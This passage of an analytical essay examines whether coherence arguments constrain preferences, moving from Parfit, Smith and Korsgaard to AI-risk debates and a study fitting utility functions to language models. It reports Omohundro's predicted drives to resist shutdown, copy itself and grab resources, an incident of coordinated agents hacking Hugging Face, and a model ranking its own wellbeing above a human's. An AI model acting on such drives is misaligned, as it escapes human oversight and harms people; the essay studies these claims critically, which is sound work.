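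| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules tested | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, subjects changed something but were still inconsistent, or changed both their choices and the rule. So most people whose choices conflicted with transitivity agreed that their choices were at fault. Savage's reaction to the Allais choices, which concern independence, was less typical. Some of those who left a conflict alone may have been tired. Subjects left conflicts alone in 31% of their first opportunities and 40% of their last, although that difference could be due to chance.

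The figure for transitivity is weaker evidence about the pizza case than it seems. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck show that only nine of the 41 cases were cycles among three gambles. Subjects repaired five of these by changing their choices, gave up the rule in two, and left two alone. The appendix does not record which of the three choices subjects reversed when they repaired a cycle.

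The other 32 cases came from a list on which subjects compared one gamble with various sums of money. Someone might take the gamble over $15 but take $14.50 over the gamble. Since $15 is better than $14.50, this is a cycle. The subject can sensibly repair it in two ways, by deciding that the gamble is worth more than $15 or that it is worth less than $14.50. Nobody will choose the third repair, deciding to prefer less money, because people agree that more money is better. The diner has no equally obvious preference among her toppings that would rule out one of her repairs.

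Other studies give mixed results. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments and then showed them their inconsistencies. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the axioms better. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, accounting for the fact that many cases came from the same people. They tested whether subjects repaired violations of each rule more often than violations of its opposite, and found a reliable difference for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks onion from all three pizzas should also pick onion when only onion and pineapple are left.

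Bayle and colleagues then tested the latter rule online with 451 new subjects. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. So people treat some violations as mistakes, but in this larger sample they usually did not change their choices to fit the rule.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people more readily correct violations of simple rules because they can see what went wrong. They also note that in Nielsen and Rehbeck's three-gamble questions, one option was clearly the most attractive. In one, the best gamble paid $11.60 on average and never less than $6, while the alternatives averaged $8 and $7.85. Anyone who had a cycle there had probably not been paying attention and would readily admit it. Mr. S., who had a sensible reason for each of his preferences about rank and salary, might be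 much slower to agree that one of them was a mistake.

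## Premises that would single out some preferences

Coherence can rule out particular rankings as well as cycles when it is combined with a view about what is better, such as that more money is better than less. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that shows how this works when several people have to agree on one ranking. Its premises are exact, so we can count the orderings that each one excludes.

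### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob are sharing a pizza with one topping. Ann's utilities are 10 for pineapple, 6 for onion and 0 for mushroom. Bob's are 0 for pineapple, 6 for onion and 10 for mushroom. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person maximises expected utility.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
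- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

group utility = a × Ann's utility + b × Bob's utility + c

The proof starts with the pair of expected utilities that each gamble over toppings gives Ann and Bob. A coin toss between pineapple and mushroom, for example, gives each of them 5. If two gambles give the same pair, Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the pair. If we mix two gambles half and half, Ann's expected utility is halfway between its values for the original gambles, and so is Bob's. The group maximises expected utility, so its utility is halfway as well, and the same reasoning works for any other proportions. If we plot the group's utility as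 a height above each pair, we get a flat surface, whose equation is the weighted sum above.

The weights determine the ranking:

| Weights, Ann to Bob | Pineapple | Onion | Mushroom | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | Onion |
| 3 to 1 | 30 | 24 | 10 | Pineapple |
| 1 to 3 | 10 | 24 | 30 | Mushroom |

Onion comes first as long as neither person counts for one and a half times as much as the other.

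The three premises also allow zero or negative weights. In this example, the premises rule out no ranking of the toppings, because no two different gambles over the three toppings leave both Ann and Bob indifferent. A group that ranked onion last would fit the formula with negative weights. To make the weights positive, we need a stronger premise, that the group prefers one gamble to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

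The stronger premise rules out two of the six strict orderings, the ones with onion last. Although Ann and Bob disagree about every pair of toppings, they both prefer onion to a coin toss between pineapple and mushroom, because onion gives each of them 6 and the coin toss gives each of them 5. A group that ranked onion below both other toppings would have to prefer the coin toss.

The premise that the group should respect what Ann and Bob agree on is modest, but coherence does not require it. A group that ignored both of them and always bought the cheapest topping would satisfy the axioms.

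### Weighing Ann against Bob

We need the weights to get from four orderings to one. Equal weights seem the obvious choice, and a premise of impartiality supports them. Under this premise, exchanging the names "Ann" and "Bob" should make no difference to how much each person counts. A group that gives Ann three times Bob's weight violates this premise but none of the others.

Even then, "equal weights" has no definite meaning until we know how to compare the two scales. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 10 gives 0, 60 and 100, which represent the same preferences. If we now add them to Ann's with equal weights, pineapple gets 10, onion 66 and mushroom 100, so mushroom comes first. We need a further premise about how many units on Bob's scale matter as much as one unit on Ann's, and we can't infer it from either person's choices between gambles.

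One proposal is to give everyone's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Ann and Bob then count equally on their original scales, and onion comes first. But suppose the restaurant adds anchovy, which Ann likes as little as mushroom and Bob rates at −30 on his original scale. Bob's new utilities are 0.75 for pineapple, 0.9 for onion and 1 for mushroom, while Ann's are still 1, 0.6 and 0. Pineapple now totals 1.75, onion 1.5 and mushroom 1, so adding a topping that neither of them would order has moved pineapple ahead of onion.

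Harsanyi thought that equal weights needed no separate moral premise. His argument, quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, is that someone judging impersonally imagines having an equal chance of being put in the place of each person affected. If their preferences satisfy the axioms, they will rank the toppings by the average of everyone's utilities, which is 5 for pineapple, 6 for onion and 5 for mushroom.

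The equal chance is an impartiality premise stated as a probability. Someone who imagines a 75% chance of being Ann also satisfies the axioms, and gets 7.5 for pineapple, 6 for onion and 2.5 for mushroom. Impersonal judgement may well require equal chances, but that requirement goes beyond coherence, as do the objective Bayesians' rules for probability. The problem of scales also remains, because the person still has to compare being Ann and getting pineapple with being Bob and getting mushroom.

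Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to groups. If onion is off the menu and Ann and Bob have equal weights, pineapple and mushroom both score 10, and so does a coin toss between them, so the group must be indifferent among all three. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both Ann and Bob a fair chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that "pineapple after a fair toss" and "pineapple without one" are different outcomes, but this saves the axioms only by adding the view that the difference in fairness matters.

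### Hume's scratched finger

Harsanyi's premises take Ann's love of pineapple and Bob's love of mushroom as given and concern only how to combine them. A stronger premise would give grounds for criticising the preferences that people start with. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason can't provide such grounds.

Hume thought reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant who adds up an account to pay a debt gets the right sum from arithmetic, but not the wish to pay. Hume argued that only another impulse can oppose an impulse, and that reason alone can't produce one. He also thought that beliefs can be false because they represent things, whereas passions represent nothing. When he is angry, he wrote, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall.

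Hume thought we can call a passion unreasonable in two senses. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit and stops on learning that it tastes bad. Or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end. Otherwise, he held, a preference isn't contrary to reason, even if someone would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger, or knowingly prefers a lesser good to a greater one. Hume didn't recommend these preferences, but he thought that we condemn cruelty through sentiment and that reason alone can't condemn it.

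The pizza diner's cycle doesn't obviously fall under either of Hume's two headings. She has no false beliefs about pizza, and each trade is an effective way to get the slice she prefers at that moment. Someone who follows this passage strictly therefore needs another premise even to criticise the cycle. Moderate followers of Hume, who require consistency, already demand more than he does here.

### Pain on a Tuesday

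Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that we have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. When we want something, our reason is usually some feature of it rather than the desire itself. For example, people read a book because it is witty or explains something. If a thing has no feature that makes it worth wanting, a desire for it gives no reason to act, and in Parfit's view that makes the desire irrational.

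Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except that he doesn't care at all about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

A simple utility function can represent his preferences. It scores each possible future as minus the total pain in it, not counting pain on Tuesdays. Agony on Tuesday scores 0 and mild pain on Wednesday scores, say, −1. If he ranks gambles by their average score, he satisfies all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

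In Parfit's story, however, the man cares about pain in the normal way on Tuesdays themselves. Suppose he is due to have the mild operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays a little to have the agonising one on Tuesday instead, and when Tuesday comes he pays a lot to change it back. Unless he foresees this, he ends up with his original appointment and less money. This loss comes from the change in his preferences at midnight. If we alter the story so that he is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays, his ranking never changes, and no seller can charge him for trades that return him to where he started.

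Parfit's case against the man therefore has to rest on something other than the axioms. In an interview, Parfit (1995) distinguished the claim that the agony being much worse is a reason not to prefer it from the claim that its being on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Both are very plausible, but they are substantive claims about pain and dates. We can't derive them from the axioms, because the man satisfies the axioms while acting against both claims. Broome's requirement of indifference would also count against him if the day of the week can't justify a preference, but the claim that it can't is also a judgement about days.

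Parfit gave two similar cases. One man cares equally about every day of the next year and half as much about every day after that. He therefore prefers three weeks of pain 13 months from now, which he counts as one and a half, to two weeks of pain 11 months from now. Another man gives generously to people who live within a mile of his home and cares little about anyone further away. Many people care more about the near future or their own community, and Parfit didn't claim that favoring one's community is irrational. He objected that these two men draw an arbitrary line, because pain 53 weeks away, for instance, is not half as important as pain 52 weeks away.

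But Parfit's premises would not help the pizza diner choose a topping. Parfit loved cold showers, accepted that others hate them, and thought neither side was irrational. He wrote that wanting to eat something because one likes the taste can't be irrational, even if it disgusts everyone else. So although he rejected Hume's view, he would have accepted any of the six orderings, provided the diner ranks the toppings by how much she likes their taste.

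### Smith on convergence

Some philosophers hope to rule out preferences like the Tuesday man's without listing what is worth wanting. They suggest that nobody would keep such a preference after learning the relevant facts and thinking clearly. Parfit pointed out that we can make this true by definition if we refuse to count anyone with the preference as thinking clearly. But then we have to decide which preferences are irrational before we can write the definition. Without such a definition, the suggestion is a prediction about clear thinkers, and it might be wrong.

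In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, whatever they had wanted at the start. He defined such agents as having no false beliefs, all relevant true beliefs, and a maximally coherent and unified set of desires. If he is right, coherence and information together would determine what is worth wanting.

Coherence in this sense is more demanding than transitivity. Someone who wants to help neighbours in need but not strangers in the same need has no cycle in their preferences. Smith's agents would look for a general principle behind their particular desires, so this person might come to want to help everyone in need. But they could make their desires just as unified by no longer wanting to help the neighbours. Requiring unity doesn't determine which of these changes to make, just as requiring transitivity doesn't determine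 how to repair a cycle.

Differences in taste are an obvious problem for convergence. Sobel (1999) observed in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that it isn't plausible that every rational person will prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith had anticipated this and treated tastes as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but can agree that a good wine bar is a reason to go out for someone who prefers wine. Two diners with opposite tastes can likewise agree that whoever prefers pineapple has a reason to order it, so even complete convergence would leave the diner's choice of topping to her own taste.

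Sobel thought this a good way to handle tastes but showed that it makes convergence harder elsewhere. He borrowed the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Disliking spinach is a matter of taste, because someone who dislikes it is usually happy to eat it in a situation where they like it. Opposing cruelty is an ideal, because someone who opposes it doesn't want to be cruel even in a situation where they would enjoy it. Dressing fashionably is a taste for some people and an ideal for others. Smith's rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree on all the ideals.

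Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replied that much of this agreement arose among people who already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary, or depended on factual mistakes, or arose because potential objectors were in no position to object. To support Smith's claim, we would need cases in which good arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree. Even those cases would cover only human beings, while the claim is about every possible rational agent.

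Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that the original argument failed. People's desires can be general, coherent and unified and still differ from one another's. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's arguments carefully and revises their own views until they fit together. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon bases morality on principles that people could agree to. To show which of them began from bad premises, if either did, we would already have to know what is worth wanting, and we were supposed to learn that from convergence.

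Smith now argues from the nature of agents. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for instance, feeds effectively on its host. Smith thinks that "agent" is such a kind, and that the best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do in any circumstances. An agent's later desires may conflict with its earlier ones, and other agents may get in its way. So it would be more reliable if it and everyone around it wanted all agents to be able to learn what they need to know and get what they want, and also wanted not to interfere when others use that ability. Smith concludes that an agent without these desires is open to rational criticism.

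This argument reaches a definite conclusion about what to want, but it relies on two steps that go well beyond the usual axioms. The first moves from the claim that certain desires would make agents more reliable to the claim that agents who lack them are at fault. Someone who cares only about pizza can rank every outcome by how much pizza it contains, without any cycles. To criticise this person, Smith needs the premise that the best theory of reasons is, other things being equal, the one on which ideal agents act on their reasons most reliably. The second step assumes that each agent has reason to meet the standard for being a good agent. David Enoch's well-known objection to arguments of this type is that someone could ask why they should care about being an agent rather than something very similar that lacks the required desires.

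### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures given at Cambridge, took a different route from coherence to content, which doesn't require everyone's desires to converge. A human being can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Korsgaard argued that anyone who does this, and who values anything at all, is committed to valuing humanity. In outline, the argument is:

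1. A reflective person can't act without treating something as a reason.
2. What she treats as a reason depends on how she sees herself, for example as a mother, a friend or a citizen. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
3. She could give up many of these identities, but she needs some identity, because without one she would have no reasons and couldn't act.
4. She has this need because she is human, in the sense of being a reflective animal that needs reasons. So in taking any of her identities seriously, she is treating her own humanity as valuable.
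5. Reasons are not private. If her humanity gives her reasons, so does everyone else's, and she must value theirs too.

This argument starts from a single preference, whereas the pizza trades need three that conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian views of this type root moral requirements in our nature as rational agents, not in our interests or desires, so the requirements bind every rational being. If the argument works, a reflective person cannot adopt many of the orderings that satisfy the axioms.

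According to step 4, if you need something in order to value anything, you must value that thing itself. A diner can't enjoy pizza without taste buds, but she may see them only as a means to enjoying it. Korsgaard's defenders reply that humanity is more than a means, because the identities get their authority from it. They argue that if the diner thought her capacity to endorse things was worthless, she would have no grounds for trusting what it endorsed. This reply has some force, but it assumes that only something valuable can give value to other things, even though people treasure poems by poets they think little of.

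Step 5 is harder to defend. Suppose Ann values her own humanity but not Bob's, and ranks every outcome by what it does for her. Her ranking can be complete and transitive. Korsgaard drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language, and claimed that reasons can't be private either. In her view, if Bob tells Ann that she is hurting him, Ann can't hear his words as mere noise, and by understanding them she acknowledges a reason to stop. But a chess player can fully understand why her opponent wants to take her queen without acquiring any reason to help. Ann seems able to understand Bob's reason without acquiring a reason to stop. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs a theory of what reasons are, and the axioms don't provide one.

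### Coherent eccentrics

Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999) responded to Korsgaard's lectures. His best-known counterexample to the idea that consistency leads to morality is an ideally coherent Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs, has thought everything through, and never acts against his own aims.

For Ann and Bob's pizza, he scores each topping as the negative of the sum of their utilities, which gives −10 for pineapple, −12 for onion and −10 for mushroom. He ranks onion last because it is the best compromise. He can rank gambles by their average score, so he satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He also satisfies Harsanyi's premise about indifference, since he is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are. He gives each of their utilities a weight of −1. Of the premises applied to the pizza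 so far, the weakest that excludes him requires preferring any option that somebody prefers and nobody objects to.

A follower of Korsgaard will say that Caligula is inconsistent, because valuing his project commits him to valuing his own humanity, and therefore his victims' humanity too. But this conflict appears only if steps 4 and 5 are correct. Someone who doubts those steps can use Caligula as a counterexample to them, while someone who accepts them will deny that a coherent Caligula is possible, so describing him in more detail won't settle the disagreement.

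Sharon Street accepts that such characters are possible and that Hume was broadly right about them. In a 2009 paper on Parfit's Tuesday case, Street argued that what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. On this view, a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, though the rest of us would have excellent reason to stop him. Street advises imagining these eccentrics in full detail. Real people with cruel desires almost always have other desires that conflict with them, and a creature without such conflicts would be very unlike a human being. As Walden describes the dispute, Street and Korsgaard both look for the standard of correctness within whatever shapes a person's behaviour. Korsgaard thinks practical reason as such is enough to supply that standard, whereas Street thinks it also depends on the person's contingent values.

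Street's version of the Tuesday man is called Indy. Every Tuesday, Indy becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but it doesn't trouble him, so his choice of the Tuesday operation looks much less strange.

The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He may be responding to a real difference in his experiences and not to the date. To test this, the post imagines giving Indy a choice. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday so that he feels no detachment, or suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer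 looks reasonable.

This is a good reply to Street's attempt to make the preference seem sensible. But an Indy who chooses intense suffering on Tuesday can still have a complete and transitive ordering. The post calls him irrational by appealing to intuition and doesn't claim to have found an inconsistency in his preferences, which is compatible with everything Parfit said.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that a view like Street's implausibly implies that someone whose judgements conflict has no reason to choose any of the available options. The diner with cyclic preferences seems to be in this position if her reasons come only from her preferences. Someone who thinks reasons can come from the pizzas themselves can at least say that the diner has a reason to eat one, because they all taste good.

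### Structural and substantive rationality

Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) names the two standards involved in these disputes. Structural rationality is having attitudes that fit together, and substantive rationality is responding properly to the reasons one has. Worsnip thinks both are genuine and neither reduces to the other. Parfit had already listed both types of fault. He wrote that some desires are irrational in themselves, and that a set of desires, such as a cycle of preferences, may be irrational even if no desire in it is.

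| Person | Do the preferences fit together? | Do they respond to reasons, by Parfit's standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Diner who ranks the toppings by taste | Yes | Yes |
| Diner with the pizza cycle | No | Nothing wrong with any one of them |
| Man who never minds pain on Tuesdays | Yes | No |
| Man who prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, mild pain on Wednesday to mild pain on Monday, and mild pain on Monday to agony on Tuesday | No | No |

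Not everyone accepts that reasons and rationality set separate standards. Kolodny suspects that only reasons matter, while Smith has tried to explain reasons in terms of ideal rationality. *Swimming Upstream* criticises Smith's account and begins by distinguishing the normativity of reasons from that of rationality. But even someone who thinks one standard ultimately explains the other can use the distinction to ask what a particular argument has shown.

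A money pump tests structural rationality, and a man who never minds pain on Tuesdays passes the test. We can still call him irrational, as Parfit did, because agony is worth avoiding on any day. The fact that a seller can't exploit him is no evidence that his preferences are reasonable. Similarly, we can condemn Caligula without showing that his preferences are cyclic.

The word "rational" can hide the difference. Suppose someone argues, "Coherence arguments show what rational agents prefer. No rational agent would choose agony over a mild pain for no reason. So coherence arguments show that we must care about pain on Tuesdays." In the first premise, "rational" has to mean structurally rational, because that is all a money pump can test. The second premise is true only if "rational" means substantively rational. The conclusion doesn't follow, because it requires the word to have the same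 meaning in both premises.

The substantive premise that agony is worth avoiding on a Tuesday may still be better supported than the money pump argument. Gustafsson's argument for a complete ordering assumes that options no longer available can't affect what it is rational to choose, and careful philosophers reject that assumption. Far fewer people doubt the premise about agony. Someone who wants to criticise the Tuesday man would do better to defend that premise directly than to argue that he can be money-pumped.

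## What coherence reveals about an AI's goals

Nobody could have worked out from the Tuesday man's coherence alone that he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. Writers who use coherence to predict what a very capable machine will want have the same problem. Omohundro responded in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" by predicting wants that almost any such machine would share.

Omohundro argued that a robot built to play chess will, unless its designers take special precautions, resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. The argument starts from coherence. Conflicting preferences waste a machine's resources, so a machine that can rewrite itself will revise them until it acts on a single utility function. It will then have reason to stay switched on, protect that function from changes and gain resources, more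 or less whatever the function ranks highest.

Researchers now call this last step instrumental convergence, and it relies on much more than coherence. Suppose one machine ranks onion pizza first and another ranks mushroom first. Both will want money because money buys pizza, but this depends on how pizza is sold and doesn't follow from transitivity. A machine that most wants to be switched off can have a coherent ordering and no wish to stay on. The drives are also only means, so we can't tell which pizza a machine prefers from the fact that it wants money.

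Yudkowsky drew a more limited conclusion in the 2017 essay, that an agent which isn't visibly defeating itself will look as if it has consistent utilities. Elsewhere he stated the idea from the observer's point of view, saying that strong enough optimisation should remove every incoherence that people could have predicted in advance.

Suppose a seller is about to make the three pizza offers to a machine that we know is coherent in this sense and wants to keep its pennies. We can predict that it will refuse at least one offer, but not which one, because that depends on its ranking. So coherence lets us predict that the machine's choices will fit together as if it had some utility function, but not what it values, such as whether it will want onion. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a machine's intelligence to let us predict its values either. He accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more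 or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

### Does coherence at least produce goals?

Some writers make the intermediate claim that a coherent machine will be goal-directed. Grace defines goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If the claim is true, we might have reason to worry about a coherent machine before we know which outcomes it favours. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* describes coherence arguments as a moderately important part of the basic case that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

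Shah used the example of a twitching robot to argue against this claim, since some utility function fits whatever the robot does. Shah later gave a simpler argument, set in a world without chance where a machine can predict everything exactly. The machine never faces a gamble, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than that it rank outcomes transitively. It could still be dangerous, but nobody could show this from the transitivity of its preferences alone.

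Shah does think, for reasons other than these theorems, that people are likely to build goal-directed machines. One reviewer of Shah's post read Yudkowsky as assuming that a machine has goals and concluding that expected utility is the right way to model it, rather than arguing that coherence implies goals.

Commenters also discussed programs that plan well without Omohundro's drives. One noted that chess programs have long been superhuman, yet nobody had seen them shut down other software to get more computing power. Another replied that this could happen by accident. A program with no memory limit might learn that searching very widely early in a game improves its later play, because the operating system closes other programs to free up memory. It could learn this without any information about those other programs. Shah's example was Google Maps, which finds good routes and doesn't try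 to acquire anything. A critic answered that Google Maps works only within the map it receives, whereas a machine that builds its own model of the world would discover that resources are useful. These disagreements are about how particular machines learn and what they can affect, and coherence doesn't determine either.

### Grace's argument about pressure

Grace replied to Shah in 2021 with two objections. The first is that Shah asked what coherence logically rules out, when we want to know what it makes more likely. Pressure towards coherence could leave every behaviour possible and still make some behaviours much more common.

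The second objection is that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can describe it as coherent. Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. If the program just likes saying yes to sales staff, nothing has gone wrong. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has reason to change, even though an outsider would see the same purchases in either case.

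Grace makes the same point with two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We would expect the second car to move once its passengers agree. Similarly, a machine with an internal conflict may change its behaviour when the conflict ends, while a machine without one has no such reason to change.

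According to Grace, pressure towards coherence can come from the machine itself, from the people or training processes that shape it, or from competition with more coherent machines. Suppose a machine treats any price from 10 to 15 blue balls as fair for a red ball. A trader can sell it a red ball for 15 and buy it back for 10, gaining five blue balls. Grace expects the machine to settle on a single price, such as 12. It is much less likely to start valuing that exact series of trades or to develop an unrelated desire. Its goals stay roughly the same, but it wastes less in pursuing them and so pursues them more forcefully. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and so at least weakly towards risk.

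This is a plausible account of how a machine might change, but it doesn't require a price of 12. A price of 11 or 14 would protect the machine from the trader equally well. The range of 10 to 15 comes from what the machine valued at the start, and its final price depends on how it repairs the conflict.

Grace also describes a machine that values red balls at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. The machine has no internal conflict pushing it to change, but its owner may still want to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the machine then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. Pressure to avoid such losses would move the machine towards the owner's prices, whatever those were.

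Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still give the common answers to the Allais choices. AI Impacts adds that a machine must be at least minimally goal-directed to begin with.

That condition was the main point of disagreement when Grace and Shah discussed the argument. Grace suggested that intelligent machines will at least weakly have goals, and that anything that weakly has goals has reason to become a machine that strongly has them. Shah regarded the first claim as a further assumption. Another critic objected that Grace relies on preferences inside the machine without satisfactorily explaining what they are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something inside a machine may count as a preference if it tends to produce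 actions favouring certain outcomes across many situations. This comes close to assuming that the machine is already goal-directed. That is a fair assumption about a machine trained to get results, but less obviously true of every intelligent machine.

### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on training

Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post that the objection misses how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning scores an AI's behaviour and strengthens whatever scores well. If the scores depend on later outcomes, an AI with circular preferences will score badly when its strategies run in circles, and training will remove those strategies. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection has done much the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they rank what they want.

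One could still describe an AI that prefers histories full of circular trades. Yudkowsky answers that training in almost any environment would eliminate such a preference. He cites "Huggingface" as a real example, apparently meaning the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that some 700 agents coordinated in the hack.

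Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that this argument has two parts. The first is that the AI cares about outcomes, and whoever makes the argument has to explain why it would. The second is that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's point about training as a valid explanation for the first part, particularly since companies already train models by scoring whether they reach a correct result. But that point is a premise about how companies train AI, and it doesn't follow from coherence. An AI could instead want to avoid all planning and act at random, and the most competent way to satisfy that desire would not involve seeking power.

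Byrnes expects future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. He stresses this assumption because no theorem guarantees it, and researchers might be able to build a safer AI that violates it.

One commenter defended a broader use of the term "coherence arguments", calling it the best available name for a wide family of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's argument about training, and said that many of these do imply goal-directed behaviour. Byrnes replied that people have used the term for the claim that effective agents act like utility maximisers, not for predictions about what AI developers will do. On the broader use, some coherence arguments do support conclusions about goals, but only because they include premises about training or competition.

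The same commenters returned to the example of the school class with a pretend stock market, where the pupils care only about making prices match funny numbers. One pointed out that these pupils would soon run out of play money, leaving more coherent traders to set the prices. This is a good reason to expect coherent traders to control such a market, but we can't infer from it what they will spend their winnings on.

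A small example shows how much Yudkowsky's argument can establish. Suppose a designer trains a machine on the pizza trades and scores only what it has at the end: 3 points for onion, 2 for pineapple, 1 for mushroom, and a small bonus for keeping the penny. A machine that accepts every offer ends with mushroom and no penny, so it scores less than one that refuses every offer. Training should therefore stop the machine from trading in a circle. It scores best by paying for pineapple, swapping that for onion and then refusing further trades.

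If the designer swaps the points for onion and mushroom, the machine does best by keeping its mushroom slice, and accepting every trade still scores less than refusing every trade. The circle loses to refusing under all six ways of assigning the three scores, so training always removes it, but the ranking that replaces it depends on the designer's scores. This result also depends on Byrnes's premise, because training would reward the circle if the designer gave a point for each completed trade and ignored the final slice.

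Even when the designer scores outcomes, the machine may learn to value something that happened to accompany high scores in training, so we have to examine the machine to find out what it values.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to do this for 23 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it preferred, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders because models often favour whichever comes first.

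The answers varied, so the researchers could not simply put the outcomes in a list. They assumed that each outcome's utility follows a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that measures its spread. The model then prefers x to y with this probability:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x over y about 84% of the time. The researchers chose the means and variances that best matched a model's answers, then tested whether these values predicted its preferences.

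The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. The largest models' preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would have cycles in a quarter of them, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

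This is good evidence that the larger models' answers are consistent within this set of questions. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treated increasing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer "no view".

The contents of the fitted utilities were more troubling. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to each country, where N is the number of people saved:

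U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" calculated that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The model also valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The ratio of ten to one is sensitive to small changes in utility. Suppose a is the same for both countries. Then the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is:

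N = e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

A ratio of 10 requires the two values of b to differ by about 2.3 times a. If the difference were half as large, the ratio would fall to about 3.2. A change in wording that shifts the utilities slightly can therefore change the ratio a great deal.

One reader found that wording did matter. The original question asked the model to compare two pieces of news, such as some number of people from one group or another surviving a terminal illness. The reader rewrote each option to add that the people in the other group die. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The reader also argued that news carries extra information. For example, someone who hears that doctors have cured an American of malaria also learns that an American caught malaria, which is unusual.

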